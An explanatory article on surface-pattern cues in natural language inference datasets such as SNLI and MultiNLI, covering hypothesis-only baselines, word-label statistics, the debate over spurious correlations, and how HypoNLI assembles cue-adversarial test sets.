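# Surface-Pattern Adversarial Test Sets for Natural Language Inference

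## What is natural language inference, and how can a sentence give away its own label?

Natural language inference (NLI), also known as recognizing textual entailment, is the task of deciding how one sentence, the premise, bears on the truth of another, the hypothesis. The hypothesis can follow from the premise (entailment), conflict with it (contradiction), or do neither (neutral). Researchers use the task to test whether a program understands language, because they reason that it has to work out what both sentences mean before it can compare them.

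The reasoning fails when the hypothesis alone gives away the label. In the best-known NLI datasets, paid workers wrote one hypothesis for each label and fell into habits, such as often using "no" or "never" in contradictions. A program can therefore guess many labels without reading the premise. A word or phrase that correlates with a label is a cue, and a model that relies on cues instead of comparing the sentences is taking a shortcut. To detect shortcuts, researchers build surface-pattern adversarial test sets from items that contain a known cue but carry a different label from the one the cue suggests, then measure how far a model's score falls.

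### The three labels

Given the premise "Two dogs are running through a field," the hypothesis "There are animals outdoors" is an entailment. "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" is neutral, since the premise leaves open the dogs' age and their reason for running. "The pets are sitting on a couch" is a contradiction, because the same dogs cannot run and sit at once. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues gave all three hypotheses as examples in their instructions to the workers who wrote the Stanford NLI corpus (SNLI), the first NLI dataset with hundreds of thousands of items (*A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, 2015).

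The standard is everyday inference, which is looser than logical proof. Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues (2020), in *New Protocols and Negative Results for Textual Entailment Data Collection*, describe it as what a reasonable person would infer from the premise. Reasonable people sometimes disagree. For example, MultiNLI, the larger successor to SNLI, pairs the premise "I am a lacto-vegetarian" with the hypothesis "I enjoy eating cheese too much to abstain from dairy." The official label is neutral, but one of the people who checked the pair chose entailment.

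A subtler difficulty is deciding whether the two sentences describe the same event. "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" contradicts "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" if both refer to the same boat, but is neutral if they refer to different boats. The SNLI team reduced this problem by tying both sentences to a single photograph, so workers could assume that "the dog" meant the same dog in each.

### How researchers score a model

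An NLI dataset has three parts. A model learns from the training data. Its developers use the development data to choose settings and compare versions, and they save the test data for the final measurement. *The RepEval 2017 Shared Task* (Nangia, Williams and colleagues, 2017) describes a competition on MultiNLI whose rules forbade training on the development sets. The organizers released the test pairs without labels, and teams uploaded their predictions to a website for scoring. Because the test labels are not public, anyone who wants to sort MultiNLI items by label usually works with the development sets.

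Accuracy is the percentage of items on which the model's answer matches the gold label, the one the dataset counts as correct. It is usually compared with the majority-class baseline, which is the accuracy of a program that always gives the most common label. NLI datasets hold nearly equal numbers of the three labels, so this baseline is near one third. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017), which introduced MultiNLI, reports a baseline of about 36% for its test data. A score of 50% on this task is therefore well above guessing.

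Fine-tuning is one of two ways to prepare a model for the task. Developers take a network already trained on large amounts of ordinary text, such as BERT or RoBERTa, and train it further on labeled NLI pairs, often several hundred thousand. These models generally reach human levels on held-out items from the same corpus, according to *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026). During training, they can also learn any regularities the workers left in the hypotheses.

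A large language model, by contrast, usually gets the task only as a written instruction. The prompt contains the premise, the hypothesis and a request to answer with one word: entailment, neutral or contradiction. This is called zero-shot prompting if the prompt includes no worked examples, and few-shot prompting if it includes a handful. Neither method changes the model's weights.

Prompted models vary widely in accuracy. On the development data from MultiNLI's training genres, *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026) reports zero-shot accuracies of 88.9% for Qwen3.8-27B, 81.5% for GPT-4o and 74.2% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, compared with 87.8% for a fine-tuned RoBERTa-base. Part of that spread has little to do with inference, since DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave its most frequent answer on 52% of the items, although each label is correct for only about a third of them.

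Smaller models can depend heavily on the form of the prompt. In *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?*, Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis (2026) tested five models of 3 to 9 billion parameters. The models' best MultiNLI scores ranged from 50% to 81%, compared with 91% to 92% for the strongest fine-tuned systems in the comparison. One of the five, Phi-4-mini, predicted only a single label when the prompt contained one example but scored 81% with fifteen. A prompted model can therefore score low because it handles the answer format poorly, which is much less likely for a model trained on the dataset's labels.

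### Writing a sentence to fit a label

For SNLI, about 2,500 workers on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk saw captions of Flickr photographs but not the photographs themselves. For each caption, a worker wrote three sentences: one that was definitely true of the scene, one that might be true, and one that was definitely false. This produced about 570,000 sentence pairs. Williams and colleagues kept the method for MultiNLI but replaced the captions with sentences from many kinds of text. They asked workers for one sentence that was "definitely correct" about the situation, one that "might be correct" and one that was "definitely incorrect".

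The method is cheap and guarantees a balanced dataset, but workers are given the label first and write a sentence to fit it. A worker who has to write false statements about hundreds of scenes will look for a quick way to do it.

*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the outcome with one SNLI premise: "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock." For the entailment, the worker who received this caption replaced the woman and two men with a rough head count: "There are at least three people on a loading dock." For the neutral sentence, the worker kept the scene and added a purpose that the caption neither states nor excludes: "A woman is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family." For the contradiction, the worker added a "not": "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks."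 Each sentence is a reasonable way to complete the task, but each contains a clue to its label that a reader could spot without seeing the premise. Gururangan and colleagues call these clues annotation artifacts. A simple classifier they trained on hypotheses alone labeled more than half of MultiNLI correctly.

The labels are still correct. The sentence about the woman who takes no money for her sticks does contradict its premise. The problem is the distribution of examples, because too many contradictions use negation words such as "not" and too few entailed or neutral sentences do.

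Gururangan and colleagues conjectured a link between the procedure and the artifacts. They noted that the example in SNLI's instructions may have primed the workers, since it turns dogs into "animals", places them "outdoors", and adds a purpose clause ("to catch a stick") to make the neutral sentence. A 2020 experiment by Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues provided firmer evidence. They had professional annotators repeat the MultiNLI procedure on sentences from Wikipedia, and gave them regular feedback that discouraged systematic patterns. The patterns still appeared, and 231 of the 255 new hypotheses containing "never" were contradictions.

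The team then gave annotators three copies of the premise to edit instead of empty text boxes. The strong association between negation and contradiction largely disappeared, and the accuracy of a model that saw only the hypotheses fell from 57.9% to 40.4%. The comparison is imperfect because many annotators worked under several procedures in turn and had received more feedback by the time they reached the later ones. Bowman and colleagues consider this bias modest, and it would have to be very large to explain a drop of this size.

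Language models have these habits too. When Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, gave SNLI's instructions to three language models, the models' hypotheses gave away their labels even more readily than the human ones. GPT-4 often contradicted a caption by saying that the people in it were swimming in a pool, a phrase that appears more than 10,000 times in about 134,000 pairs. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) found a similar pattern when two newer models wrote hypotheses to MultiNLI's instructions, with 39% of the contradictions containing a negation word. Some of that may be imitation, because the prompts included real MultiNLI pairs as examples.

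The writing habits that matter in MultiNLI are mostly ones its workers share, even though the workforce was small and its most productive member wrote nearly a tenth of the examples that Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) examined in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* Personal style carries some information, since adding each writer's identity to a BERT model's input raised its accuracy from 82.9% to 84.5%. But when Geva and colleagues held out all the items by one of the top writers and then moved a portion of them into the training data, accuracy on the rest barely changed. The same step brought gains of 10 to 20 points on two question-answering datasets.

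### How MultiNLI is put together

Williams and colleagues wanted a test that was broader than photo captions and that showed whether a model works on kinds of text that were not in its training data. They took premises from ten genres of American English and supplied training data for only five.

| Genre | Source of the premises | Training pairs | Writing prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiction | Novels and stories, 1912–2010 | 77,348 | Its own |
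| Government | Reports, speeches, letters and press releases from government websites | 77,350 | Written non-fiction |
| Slate | Articles from the magazine *Slate*, 1996–2000 | 77,306 | Written non-fiction |
| Telephone | Transcribed phone conversations, 1990–91 | 83,348 | Spoken |
| Travel | Berlitz travel guides | 77,350 | Written non-fiction |
| 9/11 | The 2004 report of the US commission on the September 11 attacks | 0 | Its own |
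| Face-to-face | Transcribed conversations, early 2000s | 0 | Spoken |
| Letters | Fundraising letters | 0 | Its own |
| Oxford University Press | Five non-fiction books on textiles and child development | 0 | Written non-fiction |
| Verbatim | Short pieces on linguistics for general readers, 1990–96 | 0 | Written non-fiction |

Each genre has 2,000 development items and 2,000 test items. These items form the matched sets for the five genres with training data. For the other five genres (the 9/11 report, face-to-face conversation, letters, Oxford University Press and Verbatim), they form the mismatched sets, which total 10,000 development items and 10,000 test items. No premise appears in more than one of the training, development and test sets.

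Four other workers labeled each evaluation pair, a check that the training pairs did not get. With the label chosen by the pair's author, this made five votes, and the gold label is the one with at least three. All five people agreed on 58.2% of the pairs, and the majority overruled the author on 5.6%. On 1.8%, no label got three votes. Those pairs have a dash in place of a gold label, and standard evaluations leave them out.

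The vote guards against wrong labels but doesn't remove cues. Checkers who read that a woman is not taking money for her sticks will rightly vote for contradiction, so the word "not", which hints at that label, stays in the test data even when the vote is unanimous.

### A change of genre and a reversal of cues

The mismatched set is a weaker test of generalization than it may appear, because its premises differ from the training data but its hypotheses were written in the same way. The hypotheses for all ten genres came from one pool of 387 workers doing the same three-sentence exercise. Three of the five mismatched genres also shared their writing prompt with a training genre. For example, workers who wrote about linguistics columns had the same instructions as those who wrote about travel guides. If "never" signals contradiction in the travel genre because of how people do the exercise,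 it should signal contradiction in the linguistics genre too.

The early scores were consistent with this. The strongest model that Williams and colleagues tested was the Enhanced Sequential Inference Model (ESIM), a neural network that aligns the words of the two sentences before it assigns a label. It scored 72.3% on the matched test set and 72.1% on the mismatched one. No system in the 2017 competition scored more than a point lower on the mismatched set than on the matched one. The organizers were surprised, and suggested that the systems had learned "reasonably domain-independent representations" of sentence meaning.

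That may be partly right, but a shortcut would also produce equal scores. The hypothesis-only classifier of Gururangan and colleagues is given only one sentence, so it cannot represent the relation between two, yet its scores were nearly as steady, at 53.9% matched and 52.3% mismatched. The results also don't show that a change of text is harmless in general, because the five mismatched genres are not that different from the five matched ones. The same ESIM model, trained on MultiNLI, scored only 60.7% on SNLI's captions, while a version trained on captions scored 86.7%.

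A test set that is adversarial to cues has to change the correlation between words and labels. In a sample of 8,500 MultiNLI training pairs that Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues examined, 90 hypotheses contained "never", and 75 of those were contradictions. A model that predicted "contradiction" for every hypothesis containing "never" would be right on 83% of the 90, and about as accurate in any new genre where the proportion held. On a test set of only the other 15, it would always be wrong, even though the genre had not changed.

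Items of this kind already exist in MultiNLI. One government premise mentions 8 million in relief for emergency housing, and its hypothesis is that the money "was still not enough to solve the problem". The gold label is neutral because the premise doesn't indicate whether the money was enough, but a model that had learned to treat "not" as a sign of contradiction would get it wrong. Such cases are not rare. Williams and colleagues report that 48% of the development pairs containing negation are contradictions, so about half have some other label. The ordinary mismatched set mixes these items with thousands of others in which the cues suggest the correct label, and a single accuracy figure averages over both.

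## Which words and phrases reveal the label, and is that always a fault?

To pick out the misleading items in a dataset, researchers first have to find which features of a hypothesis correlate with which label. They can train a hypothesis-only model, a classifier that never receives the premises, and see how far above chance it scores. The score indicates how much the hypotheses reveal about the labels overall, and word statistics then show which words are involved. Researchers dispute whether these correlations are faults in the data, because a word like "not" often does decide whether a sentence contradicts its premise.

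### Training a model without the premises

For their hypothesis-only model, Gururangan and colleagues used fastText, an off-the-shelf text classifier that treats a sentence as an unordered collection of words and neighboring word pairs. It labeled 67.0% of SNLI's test items correctly, against a majority-class baseline of 34.3%. On MultiNLI, its scores were a little over 50%, against baselines of about 35%. Two other classifiers gave similar results, so the choice of fastText made little difference.

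In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) ran the same check on ten datasets. They adapted InferSent, a neural network that normally encodes both sentences, to encode only the hypothesis. They grouped the datasets by how they were made. In elicited datasets such as SNLI, people wrote the hypotheses. In judged datasets, people only labeled pairs that a program had put together. In recast datasets, a program converted annotations from another language task into labeled pairs.

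| Origin | Dataset | Hypotheses | Hypothesis-only accuracy | Majority-class baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elicited | SNLI | Workers' sentences about photo captions | 69.0% | 34.3% |
| Elicited | MultiNLI, matched | Workers' sentences, training genres | 55.5% | 35.5% |
| Elicited | MultiNLI, mismatched | Workers' sentences, other genres | 55.2% | 35.2% |
| Judged | SciTail | Answers to school science questions, as statements | 66.6% | 60.0% |
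| Judged | JOCI | Machine-generated common-sense inferences | 62.6% | 57.3% |
| Judged | SICK | Rule-edited versions of existing sentences | 56.9% | 56.9% |
| Judged | Add-one RTE | Premises with one adjective more or less | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| Judged | MPE | Simplified photo captions, each with four premises | 42.4% | 42.4% |
| Recast | SPR | Template sentences about participants in an event | 86.6% | 65.4% |
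| Recast | FN+ | Premises with a paraphrase in place of one word | 61.1% | 57.5% |
| Recast | DPR | Premises with a noun in place of a pronoun | 50.0% | 50.0% |

The model beat the baseline on six of the ten datasets, by about 35 points on SNLI and 20 on MultiNLI. This fits the idea that a sentence written to match a label carries traces of that label. The MultiNLI figures are for development data, and the others are for test data.

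Such traces can also come from sources other than people's writing habits, since the gap on SPR is as large as the one on MultiNLI. SPR's hypotheses follow templates such as "X was sentient", and a model can often guess the answer from the noun, because experts are sentient and a campaign is not. Given only the hypotheses, the model beat the best published result on SPR, which was 80.6%. In FN+, the giveaway seems to have been bad grammar, since a poor paraphrase can make a sentence both ungrammatical and no longer entailed by the premise. Among the hypotheses the model labeled correctly, Poliak and colleagues inspected 50 labeled as entailed and 50 labeled as not entailed, and found that 44 of the first group were grammatical but only 10 of the second.

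Later models predict the label from the same hypotheses more accurately than fastText did, so the fastText figures were a lower bound on how much the hypotheses reveal. In *Adversarial NLI* (2019), RoBERTa trained on only the hypotheses of SNLI and MultiNLI combined scored 71.8% on SNLI and 62.0% on each of the two MultiNLI development sets. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues, 2023) reports 61.7% on MultiNLI for another pretrained model, T5-1.1-large.

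Some of the increase may come from general knowledge rather than from workers' habits. A model trained on a lot of text can often predict whether a hypothesis is plausible without seeing the premise. Poliak and colleagues accept that using world knowledge this way may be a legitimate part of understanding language, but they think interesting inference should depend on both the premise and the hypothesis.

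In some other NLI datasets, the hypothesis reveals less about the label. Elazar and colleagues' hypothesis-only models beat the majority-class baseline by only 10.5 points on RTE, a much smaller dataset, and by 7.4 on WANLI. *Adversarial NLI* introduced a dataset collected over three rounds, in which writers tried to fool a model. RoBERTa trained only on that dataset's hypotheses scored 51.0% on the first round and about 42% on the other two. Chance is 33%, so the hypotheses apparently still contained some clues to the label.

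A dataset can contain cues even if a hypothesis-only model scores at chance on it. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) shows this with a modified version of SNLI. Every hypothesis appears three times, once with each label, and the premise is the name of the label. A hypothesis-only model cannot beat chance on this data, but a model given both sentences can get every item right by reading the answer from the premise.

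SICK may be a less artificial case. Gururangan and colleagues cite earlier work in which features such as negation and the overlap between the two sentences predicted SICK's labels well. Poliak and colleagues' hypothesis-only model, however, did no better on SICK than always guessing the most common label. It could not use features that involve the premise, such as overlap, and SICK's roughly 10,000 pairs may be too few for a neural network to learn the others.

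High scores also have limits. They describe the data, but Elazar and colleagues stress that a model trained on both sentences may not use the same information. Testing whether it does requires separate experiments. Schlegel, Nenadic and Batista-Navarro (2020) point out in *Beyond Leaderboards*, their survey of these methods, that an accuracy figure also doesn't identify the words behind it.

### Scoring individual words

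To find the words, Gururangan and colleagues computed the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between each word and each label in the training data:

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / ( p(word) × p(label) ) ]

The numerator is how often the word and the label occur together. The denominator is how often they would occur together if they were unrelated. PMI is zero when the two are equal and positive when the word and the label occur together more often than they would if unrelated.

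Raw PMI overrates rare words. Suppose that in a dataset with equal numbers of the three labels, one word occurs 5 times, always in contradictions. Another occurs 3,000 times, with 2,400 in contradictions and the rest split evenly between the other two labels. Using natural logarithms, the rare word gets a PMI of 1.10 and the common one 0.88, although five occurrences are very little evidence. Gururangan and colleagues therefore used add-100 smoothing, adding 100 to every count before computing the probabilities. The rare word's counts of 0, 0 and 5 become 100, 100 and 105, and its PMI drops to about 0.03, while the common word's drops only to 0.82.

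The words at the top of the resulting lists suggest how workers approached the task. Words typical of entailed hypotheses include general terms, such as "animal" for a dog, "instrument" for a guitar and "outdoors" for a beach. Vague quantities such as "some" and "various" are also typical, since a worker can make a true sentence by being less specific than the premise. Neutral hypotheses are marked by modifiers ("tall", "sad", "popular"), superlatives ("first", "favorite", "most") and "because", which introduces a reason. The words "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" are typical of contradictions. In SNLI, so are "sleeping", which conflicts with almost any activity in a photograph, and "cat", probably because so many of the photographs show dogs.

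Poliak and colleagues used a simpler measure, the conditional probability of a label given a word:

p(label | word) = count(word, label) / count(word)

When the three labels are equally common, the conditional probability of a label given a word ranks words in the same order as unsmoothed PMI, because PMI is then the logarithm of three times that probability. The probability is easier to interpret because it equals the accuracy of guessing that label whenever the word appears.

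Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *HypoNLI*, computed these probabilities for both large datasets. For each label, the table gives three of the strongest single words among those that occur in at least 500 SNLI or 200 MultiNLI training items. Capital letters in the table matter because Liu and colleagues counted "No" at the start of a sentence separately from "no" elsewhere.

| Label | SNLI | MultiNLI |
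|---|---|---|
| Entailment | outdoors (78.8%), sport (75.1%), instrument (74.4%) | Several (54.7%), Yes (54.4%), various (53.7%) |
| Neutral | vacation (91.0%), winning (89.9%), favorite (88.7%) | addition (69.6%), also (68.6%), locals (65.7%) |
| Contradiction | Nobody (99.7%), No (95.8%), cats (93.4%) | None (85.4%), refused (80.5%), never (79.0%) |

MultiNLI's words are weaker cues than SNLI's for every label, which matches its lower hypothesis-only scores. In both datasets, entailment has the weakest cues. Tan, Shen and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating Biases in Textual Entailment Datasets*, suggest that this is because a worker can write an entailed sentence by leaving out details, which doesn't require any particular vocabulary.

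Conditional probability, like raw PMI, is unreliable for rare words, so researchers usually set a minimum count. Poliak and colleagues ignored words that occurred fewer than 5 times, and Liu and colleagues set the minimum at 50. Tan and colleagues studied pairs of neighboring words and considered only those that occurred more than 200 times. They ranked the pairs by entropy, a measure of how evenly a pair is spread over the three labels, starting with the least even. The top pair in SNLI was "nobody is", which favors contradiction by 222 to 1. The top pair in MultiNLI, "and never", favors contradiction by only 8 to 1.

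Single words account for most of fastText's lead over the majority-class baseline. Liu and colleagues trained a small neural classifier whose only inputs were words that occur with one label more than half the time. It scored 60.2% on SNLI and 49.6% on the mismatched development data, compared with 67.2% and 52.5% for fastText in the same experiments. Its lead over the baseline was about four fifths of fastText's. Short multi-word patterns, such as "There are no", which occurs with the contradiction label 92.4% of the time in MultiNLI, accounted for the rest of the gap between the two classifiers on the mismatched data.

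No one word contributes much to these totals. Gururangan and colleagues note that even the most telling words are not very frequent, and conclude that workers used many different tricks. A model that had learned only that "Nobody" signals contradiction would almost always be right about the SNLI sentences that begin with it, but would have to guess on all the others. How much a cue helps a model therefore depends on its coverage, the share of items in which it appears, and on its conditional probability.

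### Sentence length

The length of a hypothesis can also reveal its label. In SNLI, neutral hypotheses tend to be long, with a median of 9 tokens (words and punctuation marks), while 60% of entailed ones have 7 or fewer. Gururangan and colleagues found that half of the hypotheses with at least 12 tokens are neutral and a similar share of those with 5 or fewer are entailments. This fits the habits that the word lists suggest, because leaving out details shortens a sentence and adding a reason lengthens it. Length is a weaker cue in MultiNLI, possibly because its premises come from more varied text.

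Workers also seem to have produced some entailments by deleting words from the premise. In SNLI, the premise contains every word of the hypothesis in 8.8% of entailments but only 0.2% of the other pairs. A hypothesis-only model cannot exploit this because it isn't given the premise.

### Telling a cue from a coincidence

Minimum counts and smoothing are rules of thumb, and the choice of 5, 50 or 200 occurrences is arbitrary. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, replaced them with a significance test. It starts from the assumption that a word has no connection with the label, so that in a three-label dataset each label should turn up in about a third of its occurrences. The test then measures how far the observed share departs from that, relative to the variation one would expect by chance:

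z = (p̂ − p₀) / √( p₀(1 − p₀) / n )

Here p̂ is the observed share of one label among the word's occurrences, p₀ is the share expected by chance (1/3), and n is the number of occurrences. For a pattern that occurs 50 times and has the same label in 70% of cases, the numerator is 0.367 and the denominator 0.067, so z is about 5.5. "There are no", at 92.4%, would reach about 17.7 if it occurred 200 times. Part of the difference comes from the higher percentage and part from the larger n, since quadrupling n doubles z when the percentage stays the same.

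The required z depends on how many words the researcher tests. At the common 1% significance level, a single word needs a z of about 2.3. But SNLI has about 28,000 distinct words, and if none of them were associated with a given label, about 280 would still pass by chance. Gardner and colleagues therefore applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. This raises the required z to about 5.0.

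The pattern with 50 occurrences would still pass narrowly, but it would fail in a search of ten million word sequences, which would require a z of about 6.0. "There are no" would pass easily in either case. The formula is also an approximation that works less well for small counts, and it treats every occurrence as independent. If one worker used a pet phrase 50 times, those occurrences are weaker evidence of a general habit than 50 from different people.

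With the z-score threshold of 5.0, a word that occurs 100 times in SNLI counts as a cue if about 57% of those occurrences have the same label, but a word that occurs 10,000 times needs only about 36%. The test therefore flags many common words that look harmless in a PMI ranking. "For" and "to", which often introduce a purpose, have the highest z-scores for neutral, and "there" has the highest for entailment.

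These slight imbalances may still influence a model. Gardner and colleagues tested ALBERT, a pretrained model fine-tuned on SNLI, on one-word inputs. On average, the 50 words with the highest z-scores for a label raised the predicted probability of that label by 8 to 15 percentage points compared with the 50 words with the lowest. One-word inputs are unnatural, so the effect may be different in full sentences.

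Because z grows with the number of occurrences, it is a poor measure of how strong a cue is. When Gardner and colleagues repeated the test on a random quarter of SNLI, far fewer words crossed the threshold, although the workers' habits were the same. The test is best for deciding whether a correlation is real, and the conditional probability then gives its strength.

### The case against every single-word cue

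Gardner and colleagues treat any departure from one third in their test as a defect because they argue that language understanding is what they call a competency problem. In such a task, no single feature carries any information about the label by itself, so p(label | feature) is the same for every label. They conclude that every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious.

Gardner and colleagues' main example comes from sentiment analysis, the task of deciding whether a review is favorable. Reviews that contain "amazing" are mostly positive, and a company that just wants to sort reviews would be right to use that fact. But a competent speaker knows that "amazing" can appear in a sarcastic remark or after a negation, and uses the rest of the sentence to work out what it means there. In their view, the correlation reflects how often people choose certain words in reviews. A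 test of understanding should remove it, because otherwise a model can get the answer without working out how the words combine.

The argument is particularly strong for NLI, where changing the premise can change the label. "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks" contradicts a premise in which she is selling them, but would follow from one in which she is giving them away. Tan and colleagues had already concluded that, without a premise, the label should be independent of the hypothesis. Ideally, each hypothesis would be paired equally often with premises that make it true, false and uncertain.

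Gardner and colleagues also offer a model of how cues arise. Suppose a person draws examples from an unbiased pool with two equally common labels. Whenever an example contains "amazing" and has a negative label, the person discards it with probability r and draws again. The person therefore keeps all the positive examples containing the word but only a fraction 1 − r of the negative ones. The positive share of the kept examples with the word is 1/(2 − r), which rises from one half when r is 0 to 1 when r is 1.

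With three labels, the same reasoning gives a share of 1/(3 − 2r) if the person discards examples with either of the other two labels at the same rate r. The 79% share of contradictions among MultiNLI hypotheses with "never" corresponds to an r of about 0.87, as if workers had discarded nearly nine out of ten entailed and neutral sentences containing the word. Gardner and colleagues don't claim that anyone writes sentences this way, only that the outcome is similar.

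Collecting more data by the same method therefore leaves the share at the same biased value and only makes the bias easier to detect. Hiring more people helps if their habits differ, because their biases then tend to cancel out. It helps much less if they share the same habit, as MultiNLI's workers largely did.

### Correlations that no one put there

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects that words can predict labels even when the data were sampled without bias. He analyzes a miniature language for restaurant reviews in which every sentence has a subject such as "the pizza", a verb that may be negated, and an adjective. The subject predicts the sentiment if reviewers like pizza more than sushi. Negation predicts it if favorable and unfavorable reviews negate verbs at different rates. An adjective such as "delicious" predicts it unless people write "wasn't delicious"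 in exactly the right proportion to cancel out "was delicious".

These correlations all vanish only if reviewers like every dish equally and negate exactly half of their statements, whatever their opinion. People don't write like that, and a larger grammar would add more conditions. Eisenstein concludes that Gardner and colleagues attribute cues too narrowly to annotators' bias, since most words in any realistic text will correlate with a label to some degree.

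He also compares their criterion with a causal one, under which a label is invariant to a feature if changing only that feature never changes the label. Replacing "pizza" with "sushi" does not change a review's sentiment, so a correlation between "pizza" and praise is a clear artifact. The correlation is also fragile, because other reviewers may prefer sushi.

The two criteria can also differ in the other direction, when a word affects the label without predicting it. For example, half of all favorable reviews might read "was great" and the other half "wasn't disappointing", while unfavorable ones are split evenly between "was disappointing" and "wasn't great". "Great" and "wasn't" would then each be as common in favorable reviews as in unfavorable ones. Neither would predict the sentiment, so the data would satisfy Gardner and colleagues' condition. Yet changing "wasn't" to "was" would reverse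 the meaning of every sentence containing it.

For NLI, neither criterion separates negation from ordinary content words. Yet many researchers feel that a model should not associate "not" with a label, although they don't mind it associating "delicious" with praise. The two kinds of word have the same status in Eisenstein's model. He argues that people have to use their knowledge of the task to justify singling out negation, because no statistic computed from the data can justify it.

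Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, extend the argument beyond single words. They give a four-item training set in which "very good" and "not bad" are positive while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word occurs once with each label, so no single word predicts the label. A model can still memorize that "very good" is positive, and it will then misread "not very good". Context can change the meaning of a phrase as well as a word, so the same reasoning applies to correlations between labels and word pairs or longer sequences. But if every sequence were equally common with every label, a model could learn nothing from the dataset.

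Schwartz and Stanovsky also consider some correlations useful. People rely on default assumptions when a text leaves things out, for example that someone who receives a gift is happy. A model that cannot revise these defaults when they fail will make mistakes, but Schwartz and Stanovsky believe a model without any would understand language less well. This objection to Gardner and colleagues is weaker for test data, because a researcher may want a model to have good defaults and still want to know whether it can override them.

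### Words that the answer depends on

In *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, Joshi, Pan and He (2022) try to supply the distinction that Eisenstein found missing, using two quantities from the theory of causation. The probability of necessity is the chance that replacing the feature would change the label, in examples that have both. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature would produce the label, in examples that have neither.

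A director's name in a film review is neither necessary nor sufficient for the label. Swapping "Spielberg" for another name doesn't change whether the review is favorable, and a good model should ignore it. Negation in NLI, however, is often necessary for the label, though not sufficient. In one example, the premise is that a price differential "compounds to a hefty sum over time" and the hypothesis is "The differential will not grow". The label is contradiction, and removing the "not" would change it. But adding "not" to an arbitrary hypothesis does not reliably produce a contradiction.

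Joshi and colleagues put word overlap between premise and hypothesis in the same class. "The actor paid the doctor" follows from "The doctor was paid by the actor", but "The teacher paid the doctor" does not, so the shared words are needed. But many sentence pairs share nearly all their words without one following from the other.

Joshi and colleagues argue that a model's answer should depend on whether "not" is present, because a model that ignored the word would be wrong very often. The mistake, in their view, is to rely on "not" while neglecting the words it combines with. To support this distinction, they added an irrelevant cue, "!!", to some MultiNLI hypotheses, mostly neutral ones. Removing information about "!!" from a model's internal representations had little effect on its accuracy, whereas removing information about word overlap reduced it sharply.

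The scheme is hard to apply precisely. Both probabilities concern sentences that nobody wrote, so estimating them means altering many examples and having people label the results. Joshi and colleagues mostly rely on judgment instead. The probabilities also depend on context. If the premise is "The woman was happy" and the hypothesis has her angrily remark "This will not work!", the anger is enough for a contradiction and the "not" doesn't matter.

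By this standard, few of the words in the lists above are irrelevant. "Cats" predicts contradiction in SNLI because of what the photographs happened to show, but within any one pair it still matters whether the animal is a cat or a dog. Sentence length is closer to the "!!", since one can usually pad a sentence without changing whether it follows from its premise.

A word can help determine the correct label and still appear far too often with that label. "Never" helps make many MultiNLI hypotheses contradict their premises, but its meaning does not require 79% of the hypotheses containing it to be contradictions. The best evidence that this figure comes from the writing task is a 2020 experiment by Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues, in which a different procedure largely removed the association between negation and contradiction. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) also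 describes the association as present in crowdsourced data but absent from text people produce under more natural conditions.

Gardner and colleagues therefore have good reason to object to a test set where guessing "contradiction" at every "never" improves a model's score, and Joshi and colleagues have good reason to deny that a model should disregard the word. The practical difference is in how to test for a shortcut. A researcher can change an irrelevant feature and check that the model's answer stays the same, but this check is useless for a word like "never", because changing it often should change the answer. Joshi and colleagues recommend keeping the word and comparing examples that contain it but have different labels. This comparison is always imperfect, because the examples must also differ in other ways, and those differences may cause the model's errors.

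## How is a test set built against these patterns?

A researcher can easily compare examples that share a one-word cue but have different labels by searching a dataset for a word such as "never" and sorting the results by gold label. In *HypoNLI*, Liu and colleagues extend this search to every frequent word and short phrase in the training hypotheses. They list the surface patterns that usually occur with one label, then select each evaluation item whose gold label differs from the one its patterns suggest. They don't write or edit any sentences.

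### Compiling the list

A surface pattern is a word or short sequence of words from a hypothesis, possibly with gaps. Liu and colleagues write each skipped word as "#", so "does not # any" matches both "does not have any" and "does not need any". Punctuation marks count as words.

Three settings define a set of patterns, H(M, t, λ):

- M is the largest number of words a pattern may have, not counting the gaps.
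- t is the largest distance between two consecutive words of a pattern, measured in skipped words.
- λ (lambda) is a threshold for the conditional probability of a label given the pattern.

A pattern b belongs to H(M, t, λ) if it is within the limits M and t, and if p(l | b) > λ for some label l.

For example, "A # # outdoors ." has a length of 3 and a largest distance of 2, and 95.9% of the SNLI training hypotheses that contain it are entailments, so it belongs to H(3, 3, 0.8). It does not belong to H(2, 3, 0.8), because its length exceeds 2, or to H(3, 1, 0.8), because its largest distance exceeds 1.

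The whole procedure has five steps:

1. List every word sequence in the training hypotheses that satisfies M and t.
2. Count how many training items contain each sequence, and how many of those have each label.
3. Discard sequences that occur in fewer than 50 items.
4. Compute p(l | b) for the rest. If it exceeds λ for some label, add the sequence to the list together with that label.
5. Find all the listed patterns in each evaluation hypothesis, and compare the labels they suggest with the gold label.

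Liu and colleagues set both M and t to 3. Under these limits, a hypothesis of ten words contains 120 candidate sequences: 10 single words, 30 pairs and 80 triples. Larger limits would produce many more candidates but few new kinds of pattern. When they raised both limits to 5 and kept λ at 0.5, the shorter patterns covered 95.4% of the list.

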